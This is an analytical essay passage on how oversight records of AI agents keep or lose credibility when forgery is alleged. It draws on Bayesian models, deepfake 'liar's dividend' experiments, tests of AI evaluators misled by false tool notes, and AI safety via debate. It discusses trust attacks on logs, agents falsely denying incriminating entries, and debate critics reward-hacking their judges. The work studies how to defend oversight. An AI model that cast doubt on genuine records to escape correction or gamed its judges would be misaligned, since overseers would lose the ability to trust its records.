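A denial becomes informative when agents lose more by denying falsely than by denying truthfully. Suppose the company sends every disputed log to an outside examiner, and an agent caught in a false denial permanently loses its permissions. Suppose agents then deny 90 percent of forged entries but only 30 percent of genuine ones. With f at 10 percent, a denial would lower the probability of guilt from 50 percent to 30, and not denying would raise it to 81. An honest agent benefits because its denial is now evidence of its innocence.

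The speaker can also offer proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and verifiable disclosure at the other. In models of verifiable disclosure, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom introduced in 1981, a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Even withholding can give information away. For example, a seller with excellent goods will publish the test results. Buyers infer that the sellers who stay silent have worse goods, which gives the best of those sellers a reason to publish too. If publishing is free and buyers know that every seller has results, this continues until only the sellers with the worst goods stay silent.

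By the same reasoning, an unsupported denial can count against the speaker. Suppose 70 percent of real forgeries leave a trace, such as an unexplained login, that the company could show to the investigator. If the company alleges forgery but shows her no trace, the probability that the entry is forged falls from 50 percent to 23 percent, and the probability that the agent is guilty rises from 50 percent to 72 percent. This inference is sound only if the company could have found the trace and had no reason to keep it private. An agent without access to login records could not produce such a trace, so its failure to produce one is not evidence either way.

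Evidence is worth less when it is easy to fake. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) describes "weakly verified disclosure", in which a sender can fabricate evidence with little effort or risk, for instance because checks rarely catch lies. Login records that the company can edit would be an example.

The investigator may also learn something from how the company responds to further checks. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that, roughly, when two people have different initial beliefs, each expects a more informative test to bring the other, on average, closer to his or her own initial belief. A company that thinks its agent is innocent should therefore expect a thorough examination of the server to help its case. If it alleges forgery but resists the examination, the investigator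 may suspect that it doesn't believe its own allegation, although cost and confidentiality are also reasons to resist.

A genuine record can also lose credibility because it lacks proof of its origin. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate how credible a political recording is when it has passed a fake detector but has no verifiable signature showing its origin. In one case, 30 percent of recordings are synthetic, and the detector catches 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine recordings. If nobody signs recordings, one that passes the detector is 96 percent likely to be genuine. If 90 percent of genuine recordings are signed, an unsigned one that passes is only 69 percent likely to be genuine, because a genuine recording would probably be signed. Similarly, if overseers start sealing their logs, their unsealed logs will probably become easier to attack.

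### Changing the facts about forgery

An adversary can move a rational evaluator who ignores bare denials only by changing the facts or revealing facts she didn't know. Planting convincing forgeries on the company's server changes the facts. If this raises f from 1 percent to 50, the investigator is right to lower the probability of guilt from 84 percent to 18. The relevant rate is the one among records she cannot tell apart from the 2:14 entry, so crude fakes that she can screen out don't change it. Convincing video forgeries have become easier to make. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, a convincing clip took a studio's budget in 2022 but only a consumer laptop by 2024.

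A list of true weaknesses is harder to assess. The company's lawyers might point out that six engineers had write access, that two of them shared a password and that a security update was late. Most servers have some weaknesses and the lawyers chose which facts to present, so the investigator should ask what they could have listed if the entry were genuine. If the list is about as bad as she expected, she should barely change her estimate of f, and if it is much worse, she should raise it.

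She cannot rationally expect evidence to raise or lower her confidence on average. Under the company's penalty for false denials, there is about a 60 percent chance that the agent denies the entry, which would lower her confidence to 30 percent, and about a 40 percent chance that it doesn't, which would raise it to 81 percent. The weighted average is 50 percent, where she began. If she were certain that the agent would deny the entry and that the denial would lower her confidence, she should already have lowered it.

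More forgery can still leave the investigator with less information. Whatever the value of f, her estimates of the probability of guilt after reading the log will average 10 percent. When f is zero, her estimate will be 91 percent if the log incriminates the agent and 1 percent if it doesn't. When f is 50 percent, it will be 18 or 2 percent. Suppose the company suspends agents who are more likely than not to be guilty. It would suspend 90 percent of guilty agents and 1 percent of innocent ones when f is zero, but none when f is 50 percent. At that rate of forgery, the log can no longer change her decision, even though the adversary has not biased her beliefs.

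### What the model assumes about evaluators

The evaluator in the model has already considered every way the log could be wrong, so telling her that anyone with write access could have typed the line doesn't change her value of f. A real investigator may never have thought about write access, and she could reasonably change her mind when someone mentions it.

The formula also uses the same value of f whether the agent is guilty or innocent. Bovens and Hartmann make a similar assumption in their basic model, where an instrument's reliability is independent of the hypothesis it tests. That independence is doubtful here, because an engineer who deleted the database by accident has a reason to frame the agent, while nobody needs to frame an agent that did it. With the numbers used here, only the rate of forgery against innocent agents affects the result, because sound and compromised channels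 are equally likely to incriminate a guilty agent. The investigator should therefore ask how likely forgery would be if the agent were innocent, which may be higher than the general rate.

The calculation also assumes that the investigator considers all the records together. Merdes and colleagues show that an evaluator who updates on one report at a time, and treats the source's reliability and the hypothesis as independent at each step, can give reports too much or too little weight. Suppose the investigator reads the log, revises both probabilities to 50 percent, and then reads the backup as if the two were unrelated. She ends with a 67 percent probability of guilt instead of 53 percent, because she has ignored that if the agent is innocent, the log is probably compromised, and if the log is compromised, so is the backup.

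The formula assumes that a forged entry carries no information about guilt. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that Bovens and Hartmann and Claveau all treat unreliable instruments this way. Merdes and colleagues discuss an alternative by Erik Olsson, in which a source may also be systematically wrong. If an evaluator knew that a source always reported the opposite of the truth, they could reverse its reports. In the same way, if forgers only framed innocent agents, proof that the 2:14 entry was forged would clear the agent, whereas in the formula it would return the investigator's estimate of guilt to 10 percent.

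AI evaluators may not combine evidence as the formula requires. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested language models on a game in which a scorekeeper reports the payout from each of two options. If the reports suddenly reverse, either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun to lie, and further reports can't show which. The models then received one independently verified result, which settled the question. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, identified a lying scorekeeper every time. But when the scorekeeper was honest and nothing had changed, it still called the scorekeeper a liar in 38 percent of cases. An evaluator with the same bias could reject a sound log even after an independent check had confirmed it. The model's accuracy also depended on which round the verified result came from, although the round had no bearing on the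 answer. The model had to answer with a single letter, without writing out its reasoning, so current models that reason at length may do better.

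## How false claims of fabrication affect evaluators

The third premise of the argument against oversight is that an adversary can lower confidence in records with less effort than overseers need to restore it. A rational investigator should not doubt a record just because someone claims, without evidence, that it was fabricated. An adversary with no real forgeries to point to therefore needs evaluators who are easier to sway.

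*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) summarises a prediction by Chesney and Citron, who named the liar's dividend: as deepfakes become more realistic, false claims that genuine reports are fake become more credible. The liar needs no technical skill, because other people's deepfakes already give listeners a reason to doubt genuine reports. The prediction could be wrong if listeners discount a denial from someone with an obvious motive, or if they trust a recording over anything the accused says about it.

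### Denials against text and against video

Schiff and colleagues tested the prediction in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, made an offensive remark. The researchers wrote responses for the politicians and randomly assigned what each participant saw. Some saw no response. Others saw the politician call the story false and add that "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there". A third group saw the politician blame enemies, partly in the words "my opponents would say anything to hurt me", according to EGAP's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, a research network's summary of the experiments. Because the scandals were real, every claim of fabrication was false. Participants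 then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The claims increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing. In one study, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also saw a claim of misinformation. Across four studies, the appeal to uncertainty raised average support by 0.17 standard deviations, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. Political psychologists consider 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one. Even people who identified with the other party became more favourable towards the politician.

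The claims mostly failed against video. Only one of four comparisons showed a gain, for the attack on opponents in November 2022. By then, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22 percent in February 2021 to 8 percent. That fits the prediction, but an election had also just taken place, which may have made people more willing to side with their own party.

One of the five studies bears directly on trust attacks because it compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial and an apology. The appeal to uncertainty beat the apology by 0.10 standard deviations. It beat the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiments show that denying a written report helps the accused, but they don't establish that attacking the evidence helps more than saying "I didn't do it".

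It is also unclear whether the claims worked by changing what people believed. In three studies they had no significant effect on belief in the story. The last study used a clearer question, whether the politician "really said" the words. Belief fell from 44 percent with no response to 36 percent after the appeal to uncertainty and 35 percent after the attack on opponents, and more people said they were unsure. Some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back. An investigator could make a similar mistake if she still thought the agent had deleted the database but felt less inclined to suspend it.

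The researchers also tested a remedy. When participants saw the appeal to uncertainty followed by a fact-check that rejected it, the politician's gain disappeared. But the gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations and of borderline significance, so there was little to remove. Participants also received the fact-check immediately and without having to look for it. Schiff and colleagues note that in ordinary life some people don't look for fact-checks or don't trust the organisations that write them. The third premise is about relative effort, and in this experiment someone else had already done the investigation for the participants.

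### A dividend for genuine video

Grohmann, Halle and Appel got a different result for video in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024 they recruited people through German-language social media and a survey website, and analysed answers from 182, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring words and pausing in odd places. The clip came with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

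Viewers rated the two politicians' leadership ability at 4.39 and 4.07 on a seven-point scale after the deepfake claim, but at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. The claim also made the videos seem less genuine. On another seven-point scale, where 4 meant undecided and 7 meant manipulated, the ratings were 5.21 and 4.12 after the claim and 4.09 and 3.32 after the apology. The claim moved the average viewer from undecided to suspicious for one politician, and from mild trust to undecided for the other. If an oversight scheme's default favours the attacker, a trust attack only has to leave evaluators undecided.

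Oddly, people who had just read a politician's apology were still undecided, on average, about whether the video was real. The slurred, halting speech in the clip may have seemed to them like a technical fault. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Seeing Believing?* that viewers judged a genuine educational video less credible when a filter laid a faint, drifting copy of the picture over it. Genuine records with innocent defects may therefore be easier to attack as fabricated.

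Doubt about the video explains only part of the advantage politicians gained by calling it a deepfake. The claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points overall. Using a statistical model, Grohmann and colleagues attribute 0.20 points of this, about a sixth, to the belief that the video was manipulated. That share is uncertain because viewers who thought well of the politician may have been more willing to call the video fake. Much of the rest could come from the harm apologising does to ratings, since a politician who apologises for being drunk at work confirms the allegation.

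The choice of comparison helps explain why the German and American results conflict. The American video experiments compared claims of fabrication with silence, while the German one compared them with a confession and apology, so the difference it found reflects both any gain from the claim and any loss from the apology. Familiarity may also matter. Grohmann and colleagues point out that half the American videos were somewhat familiar to participants, and that people tend to find information more accurate when they have seen it before. They chose American politicians for a German audience partly to avoid this.

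An earlier Dutch experiment separates the two explanations because it used an unfamiliar video and a control group that saw no accusation. *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!* (Hameleers and Marquart, 2023) showed 788 people a genuine clip in which Frans Timmermans promoted the European Union's climate policy. Some then read an invented fact-check that called the video either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both versions lowered the video's credibility, and the effect was still there three days later. So a false accusation can make an unfamiliar video less credible even when the comparison is not with an apology.

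The size of the effect is less certain. In a pretest with 108 people, credibility on a seven-point scale fell from 4.37 to 3.84 after the accusation of inaccuracy and to 3.78 after the deepfake accusation. In the main experiment, two groups that had not yet seen an accusation differed significantly from each other, which suggests a good deal of noise. The accusation also appeared to come from an independent checker, so it should have carried more weight than a suspect's denial.

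Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it did about as much damage. Hameleers and Marquart suggest that any accusation may lead people to stop taking a video at face value, even if they also doubt the accusation. If so, an attacker could do damage without being trusted. Restoring trust would also be harder, because this attack used the same format that overseers would use to restore it.

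But lower credibility barely changed the Dutch participants' support for the climate policy. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* also reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched deepfakes such as one of a person appearing to confess to a crime. The videos still influenced viewers who had been explicitly warned that they were fake. This suggests that a genuine record may keep much of its influence when someone falsely claims it is fake.

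### Suspicion of real speech

Liars would also benefit if people came to doubt authentic recordings before anyone called the recordings fake. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) report signs of this from an online game in which players judge whether a voice clip is real or fake. They compared 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players with results from 472 players of an earlier version, described in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021). Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, falling from 72.9 to 71.2 percent, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners are no worse at hearing flaws in synthetic speech but have become more sceptical of all recordings.

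Signal detection theory can test that conclusion because it separates the ability to tell two things apart from a tendency to favour one answer. Suppose each clip gives the listener an impression of fakeness that varies in strength but is stronger on average for fakes. The listener answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of fake and real clips, measured in standard deviations. Bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative value means that the listener leans towards answering "fake".

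Let H be the share of fake clips that listeners call fake and F the share of real clips that they call fake. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. If the impressions follow normal curves of equal width, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In 2021, H was 0.729 and F was 0.273, which convert to z-scores of 0.61 and −0.60. In 2026, H was 0.712 and F was 0.359, which convert to 0.56 and −0.36.

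| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake clips called fake (H) | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips called fake (F) | 27.3% | 35.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Bias (c) | about 0 | −0.10 |

Listeners leaned towards "fake" in 2026, but they had also become worse at telling real speech from fake. Greater suspicion alone would have raised accuracy on fakes to about 80 percent, but accuracy barely changed because lower sensitivity offset the gain. Both changes reduced accuracy on real speech, which fell by 8.6 percentage points. Lower sensitivity accounts for about 5 of those points, and the lean towards "fake" accounts for the rest.

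Even that lean may reflect what players learned during the game rather than a general distrust of speech. Overall accuracy in 2026 was 68.7 percent, much closer to the accuracy on fakes than to the accuracy on real clips. This implies that about 65 percent of the judgments concerned fakes, although the game was supposed to offer both kinds equally often. Players saw the right answer after every round, so they could have learned that "fake" was more often correct.

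The clips had also changed. In 2021 the real and fake clips all came from one research collection, and 13 systems had made the fakes. In 2026 the real clips came from three other collections and the fakes from 138 systems. Better fakes would reduce sensitivity, and stranger-sounding real clips would reduce accuracy on real speech, even if listeners had not changed. The 2021 players also had more practice. The earlier analysis included only people who had played at least ten rounds, and they played about 32 on average. The later one included anyone who had played at least five, and they played about 20 on average. In the 2026 game, accuracy was 67 percent in players' first five rounds and 71 percent among those who had played more than 15. Playing the 2021 clips to new listeners would show how much of the change is in the listeners.

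An ordinary listener's opinion was weaker evidence in the 2026 game than in 2021. A verdict of "fake" multiplied the odds that a clip was fake by about 2.7 in 2021 and by about 2.0 in 2026. A software detector judged 94.5 percent of the 2026 rounds correctly, so an evaluator with the right tool does not have to rely on listening. However, Müller and Choong warn that such detectors do poorly on synthesis systems that are new to them.

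### Whom people choose to doubt

Few commenters believed the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol when he claimed in a July 2023 post, during Sudan's civil war, that AI had produced a leaked recording of him and two others. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, coded 105 of the most-liked comments under the post. About 91 percent rejected Ardol's claim and 2 percent accepted it. Of the reasons Mohamed identified in the sceptical comments, 35 percent were that AI could not have made the recording, and 16 percent were about Ardol's reputation. One commenter pointed out that the voices overlapped and a navigation device was audible in the background.

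The commenters reasoned differently about an actual deepfake. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a fabricated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to discuss attacking civilians. About 82 percent of 106 comments expressed distrust. Of the reasons given, 37 percent concerned the presenter and his motives, and only 10 percent concerned AI or fabrication. Many commenters were right to distrust the post, but their reason would also have led them to reject a genuine recording from the same man. Some accepted the recording and defended what the army chief seemed to say.

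Comments are a crude measure of belief. People who comment on political posts may be more partisan than those who only read them, and the coding depended on Mohamed's interpretation. Ardol's critics also had an argument that becomes weaker as voice cloning improves. In the 2026 listening game, players identified only 61 percent of the fakes made by commercial systems.

A campaign about another Sudanese leader had more success. Early in the war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti, who commands the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead and that AI had generated the videos showing him alive. The fact-checking organisation Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a later video of him, 47 percent distrusted it or were unsure. This was more than a trust attack, because the campaign also claimed that he had died, and prominent politicians endorsed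 that account. It also had an audience that wanted to believe it, whereas Ardol was a discredited man defending himself. Similarly, managers who depend on an agent might be more likely than an outside auditor to believe its denial.

### When the evaluator is a model

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, examined how AI models treat false statements about evidence, with code as the evidence instead of logs. They asked eleven model configurations to look for security flaws in short pieces of software and gave them notes that seemed to come from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. A careful reading of the code could refute either kind.

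The model deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80 percent of its answers and false assurances in only 28 percent. With false assurances, it found 64 percent of the flawed functions, compared with 75 percent when it had true notes about the same operations. But with false alarms, it correctly cleared 79 percent of the repaired functions, up from 67 percent, apparently because it looked for the check and found it.

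Liu and Gao then tested seven further models, and six were more easily swayed by false assurances than by false alarms. Four of the seven found significantly fewer flaws after false assurances, a drop of 13 to 19 percentage points. However, qwen-plus, one of the earlier models, disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and kimi-k2.6 disputed both at similar rates.

It is unclear whether a trust attack would work more like an alarm or an assurance. "Someone forged this log" is an alarm about the log, which might prompt a model to look for tampering. It is also an assurance about the agent, which might lead the model to stop examining what the agent did. Even if the model treated the claim as an alarm, it might not be able to dismiss it as easily as the code auditors did. They could find the supposedly missing check in the code, but a log doesn't contain proof of its own authenticity,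 so the model could search for tampering and still doubt the log.

Models can often refute false notes if they have to check them. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to test each claim against the code in a separate step, it refuted 76 percent of the false assurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. In a later test on unseen software, they gave the results of this step to the auditing model, and its accuracy under false assurances rose from 54 to 66 percent. A second model improved by only six points, which could have been chance. Just telling the auditor to treat assurances as unverified seemed to help at first, but the effect did not replicate.

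The checking step also rejected 45 percent of the tool's true warnings. A log entry that incriminates an agent is a warning too, and a model with the same tendency might dismiss it, much as the model in Nik Khah's experiment often dismissed an honest scorekeeper. Overseers would need to test a model evaluator on genuine records as well as forged ones.

### From viewers to overseers

An accusation without evidence should be less likely to sway a trained overseer than the people in the political experiments, who judged a single story, could not investigate it and lost nothing by being wrong. The overseer can request the provider's copies, examine the server's login records and find out how often its logs have been wrong before. She may also have to justify her decision to someone else.

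Technical experience alone may not be enough. Among the 2021 listeners, people who rated their computing knowledge highly did no better than the others. In 2026, the self-described experts scored about 4 percentage points higher. Both results concern hearing, and participants rated their own skill, so they are weak evidence of how well a log specialist would do. Dashti expects professional judges to face the same tactic, but supports this with a legal argument rather than an experiment.

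Logs are text, the format in which false claims of fabrication worked best. If viewers resisted such claims about video because they thought video was hard to fake, the claims should work better against logs, which are easy to forge. But the written scandals were reports of what a politician had said, so readers could blame a biased journalist, whereas a log entry normally has no journalist behind it.

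The wording of the denials may also explain some of the difference between text and video. The politician only had to call the text story untrue, but claimed that the video was a deepfake, which someone would have needed some skill to make. An agent that calls its log a forgery is likewise alleging that someone faked the evidence, even though the log is text.

An average shift in opinion also matters more to a politician, who gains from every extra supporter, than to an overseer, who has to make one decision. Suppose a company suspends any agent that is more likely than not to be guilty. Suppose also that a false denial lowers an investigator's confidence in the agent's guilt by nine percentage points, roughly the largest fall in belief in the American experiments. If she had an incriminating log she knew nobody could have forged, her confidence would fall from 91 percent to 82, and she would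 still suspend the agent. If there was a 10 percent chance the log was forged and her only other record was a backup run by the same administrator, her confidence would fall from 53 percent to 44, and the agent would return to work.

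## What debate needs from its evidence

An investigator who hears that someone forged the 2:14 log entry might have two AI systems debate that claim in front of her. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed such debates for questions too hard for the judge to answer alone. The systems each state an answer, then take turns making short statements. One side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. If so, a system trained to win debates should learn to be honest.

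Suppose a debater, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, so Alice must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can test whether it is prime.

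Irving and his co-authors proved a general version of this result. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a fast procedure can check. PSPACE is the apparently much larger class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. A fast judge can settle questions in NP if she hears from one system, and any question in PSPACE if two systems with unlimited computing power debate perfectly. The proof assumes that she rules correctly on the last small claim.

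A debate about what an agent did at 2:14 last Tuesday ultimately rests on a record, because the judge can't test the claim herself as she could test whether a number is prime. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit, writing that when debaters reveal parts of something the judge can't see in full, debate "only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Their example is an argument about a coin toss in which nobody shows the coin.

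Later plans for debate rely on the same assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which people rule only on the final sub-problem. The argument requires "good human input", meaning that these rulings reward correct answers reliably enough.

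### Experiments with guaranteed evidence

In the 2018 paper's main experiment, two programs saw an image of a handwritten digit and argued for different digits. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. With six pixels chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent. The liar could pick misleading pixels, but the rules didn't let it change a pixel's colour or dispute one its opponent had revealed.

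Irving and colleagues also built a website where people can play a version of debate. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk freely to a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to agreeing with her. One pixel that the judge can trust can therefore keep a whole conversation honest, and in informal games the honest player usually won. But if a player could plausibly say that the website displayed the wrong colour, revealing the pixel would only start another argument.

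In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. Software marked a debater's quotation as verified if it matched the story's text. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88 percent of the time after a debate and 78 percent when a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong. People who saw only the question and the answers chose correctly 60 percent of the time. When language models were the judges, they chose correctly 76 percent of the time after a debate, 54 percent with a single model arguing, and 48 percent with only the question and the answers.

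In an experiment described in the paper's appendix, the researchers removed parts of the exchange. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, accuracy was highest when debaters could only quote and lowest when they could argue but not quote, because the debater defending the wrong answer could then lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotations made the judge less accurate, so in this experiment the debaters helped mainly by finding the right passages.

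The software checked only whether a quotation matched the story, and everyone accepted the researchers' copy. In the case of the deleted database, a similar tool could confirm that a debater quoted the 2:14 entry correctly, but not that the agent caused the entry. Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can offer verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story that made its answer right.

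### Debates since then

More recent experiments use stronger models and harder tasks, but still supply evidence that nobody disputes. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with firm views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while advice from a single model left it at about 60 percent. The researchers gave the models reference sources to cite, so the judges had little reason to ask whether the sources were real.

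In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything relevant. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, another criticised the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Because the judge has the program, it can check a claim that the program fails on a certain input by working through that input.

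In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model through debates about mathematics problems. When the model was trained only to convince a weaker AI judge, it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its scores rose while its answers got worse. Adding a critic largely prevented this. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, compared with 72.6 percent without it, and then held steady. Training against the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

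The critic could exploit the judge too. Before Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words, its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. They think that training by debate will probably produce this sort of manipulation unless the rules restrain the debaters. Their mathematics problems contained no records to dispute, but a critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer might well learn to call genuine records forged if that worked.

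Results also vary between judges. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could be due to chance.

### Arguments that survive a few errors

The 2018 proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real debaters sometimes can't, because an argument may be obfuscated, meaning that it contains a flaw neither debater has the computing power to locate. Suppose Bob says that a number hundreds of digits long is prime because it has no factors below a certain size and none above it. Alice can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so she knows that one of his two claims is false. To say which one, she might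 have to find a factor, and that could take longer than the age of the universe. Honest arguments can be long and complicated too, so a judge who hears only that there must be a mistake somewhere can't tell whether the argument is honest or obfuscated.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, deal with this by accepting only arguments that would survive a few errors. Bob then doesn't need to know where the flaw is, because a false conclusion requires many false claims and he can find one by sampling. The debate has four steps:

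1. Alice answers the question, splits her answer into smaller claims and marks each one true or false. Under a rule that everyone accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, her marks must produce her answer.
2. Bob works out how easily errors in those marks could change the answer. If the answer is too sensitive to errors, he objects and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks one of the smaller claims at random, and Alice must defend it in the same way.
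4. After an agreed number of rounds, the judge rules on the one claim that remains. Alice wins if the ruling matches her mark.

In the paper's example, an AI agent doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the subject support it. Each smaller claim is that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption. Alice marks two-thirds of the papers as supporting it. If most papers don't actually support it, she must have wrongly marked at least 2/3 − 1/2, or one-sixth, of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds she marked, so his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/6 divided by 2/3, or one in four. With ten independent picks, he would have at least a 94 percent chance of catching her.

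Suppose instead that Alice says 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. One wrong mark would change the result, and a random pick would find it only one time in fifty. Bob can object that this argument is too sensitive. Alice then loses even if all 50 marks are right, so an honest Alice has to find a less sensitive argument.

Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, ρ (rho). A sensitive block is any set of marks that would change the answer if all of them were wrong. Bob gives each claim a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that achieves this. He then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, so whenever Alice's answer is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false claim. In the two-thirds example ρ is 4, and with 50 papers out of 99 it is 50. If an argument has n steps that must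 all be true, each step is a sensitive block on its own, so ρ is n.

When Alice's answer is false, each round keeps a false claim in play with probability at least 1/ρ. The chance of catching her over d rounds is then at least 1/ρ^d, so catching her reliably takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With ρ at 4 and three rounds, each debate catches her at least one time in 64, so about 290 debates would catch her with 99 percent probability. If each claim split into 99 smaller ones, checking every final claim instead would take 970,299 rulings. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it learns about the judge's opinions only by asking her questions and every final claim needs its own question.

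The guarantee for an honest Alice is stronger. If her argument is sturdy enough and she marks every claim correctly, she wins every debate, no matter how Bob plays. The proof models the judge as an oracle, so the judge's ruling on the last claim is correct by definition.

### One doubt about a shared archive

Li and colleagues don't consider attacks on authenticity, but their example can be extended to cover one. Suppose Alice is honest and 66 of 99 papers really do support the assumption, but Bob wants the judge to reject the assumption. If a paper no longer counts as support once he has discredited it, he has to discredit 17 of them, one by one, to bring the total down to 49. But if all 66 came from the same online archive, he can instead suggest that someone altered the archive's files. If the judge accepts this one doubt, Alice has no supporting papers left.

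The problem would barely change the result of the sensitivity test. Suppose Alice states that her argument also depends on the archive being sound. That claim is a sensitive block on its own, so it gets a weight of 1, and ρ rises only from 3.9 to 4.9. The test measures how hard it would be to find a false claim, and a false claim about the archive would be easy to find. It doesn't measure whether the judge could settle the claim once Bob had picked it.

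Repeating the debate would make things worse for Alice. An honest debater never loses under an infallible judge, so the protocol treats a single loss as proof that she lied. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of genuine papers, at random. Alice would then have a 56 percent chance of losing at least one of 16 debates. If the judge came to distrust the archive, Alice would lose every debate that ended at one of its papers. Bob could choose any of them to examine, because the same objection would work against them all.

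Alice would be safer if her 66 papers came from several archives. If five archives each held 13 or 14 of them, discrediting one would leave her with at least 52, which is still a majority, so Bob would have to convince the judge to doubt two. The archives would have to be independent, just as a second log helps only if the same intruder couldn't have forged both. An agent's records often resemble the single archive. A debater might cite 66 entries that show the agent behaving properly, all written by one harness and stored on one server.

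### Where a dispute over authenticity can end

Alice could use the next round to argue that the archive is authentic. She might cite access records showing that nobody changed the files. Bob could reply that someone forged those records, and if she cited a backup of them, he could dispute that too. Each reply brings in another record with its own custodian, and each extra round multiplies the number of debates needed by up to ρ.

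A dispute can only end when it reaches evidence that neither debater can reject without losing. The image game had such evidence because its rules guaranteed that the pixels were genuine, and the debates about stories had it because everyone accepted the text. In mathematics, the judge can do the last step of the calculation herself. In a dispute about what a program does, she can run the program. A cryptographic seal can settle whether anyone changed an exhibit after it was sealed.

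Nothing of this kind exists for the 2:14 entry unless someone arranged it before the deletion. For instance, the company and its customers could have agreed to treat the model provider's copies as decisive. Both sides would accept this more easily before an incident, when neither knows whose case the copies will support. Afterwards, the side whose case they weaken has a reason to object to the provider as well.

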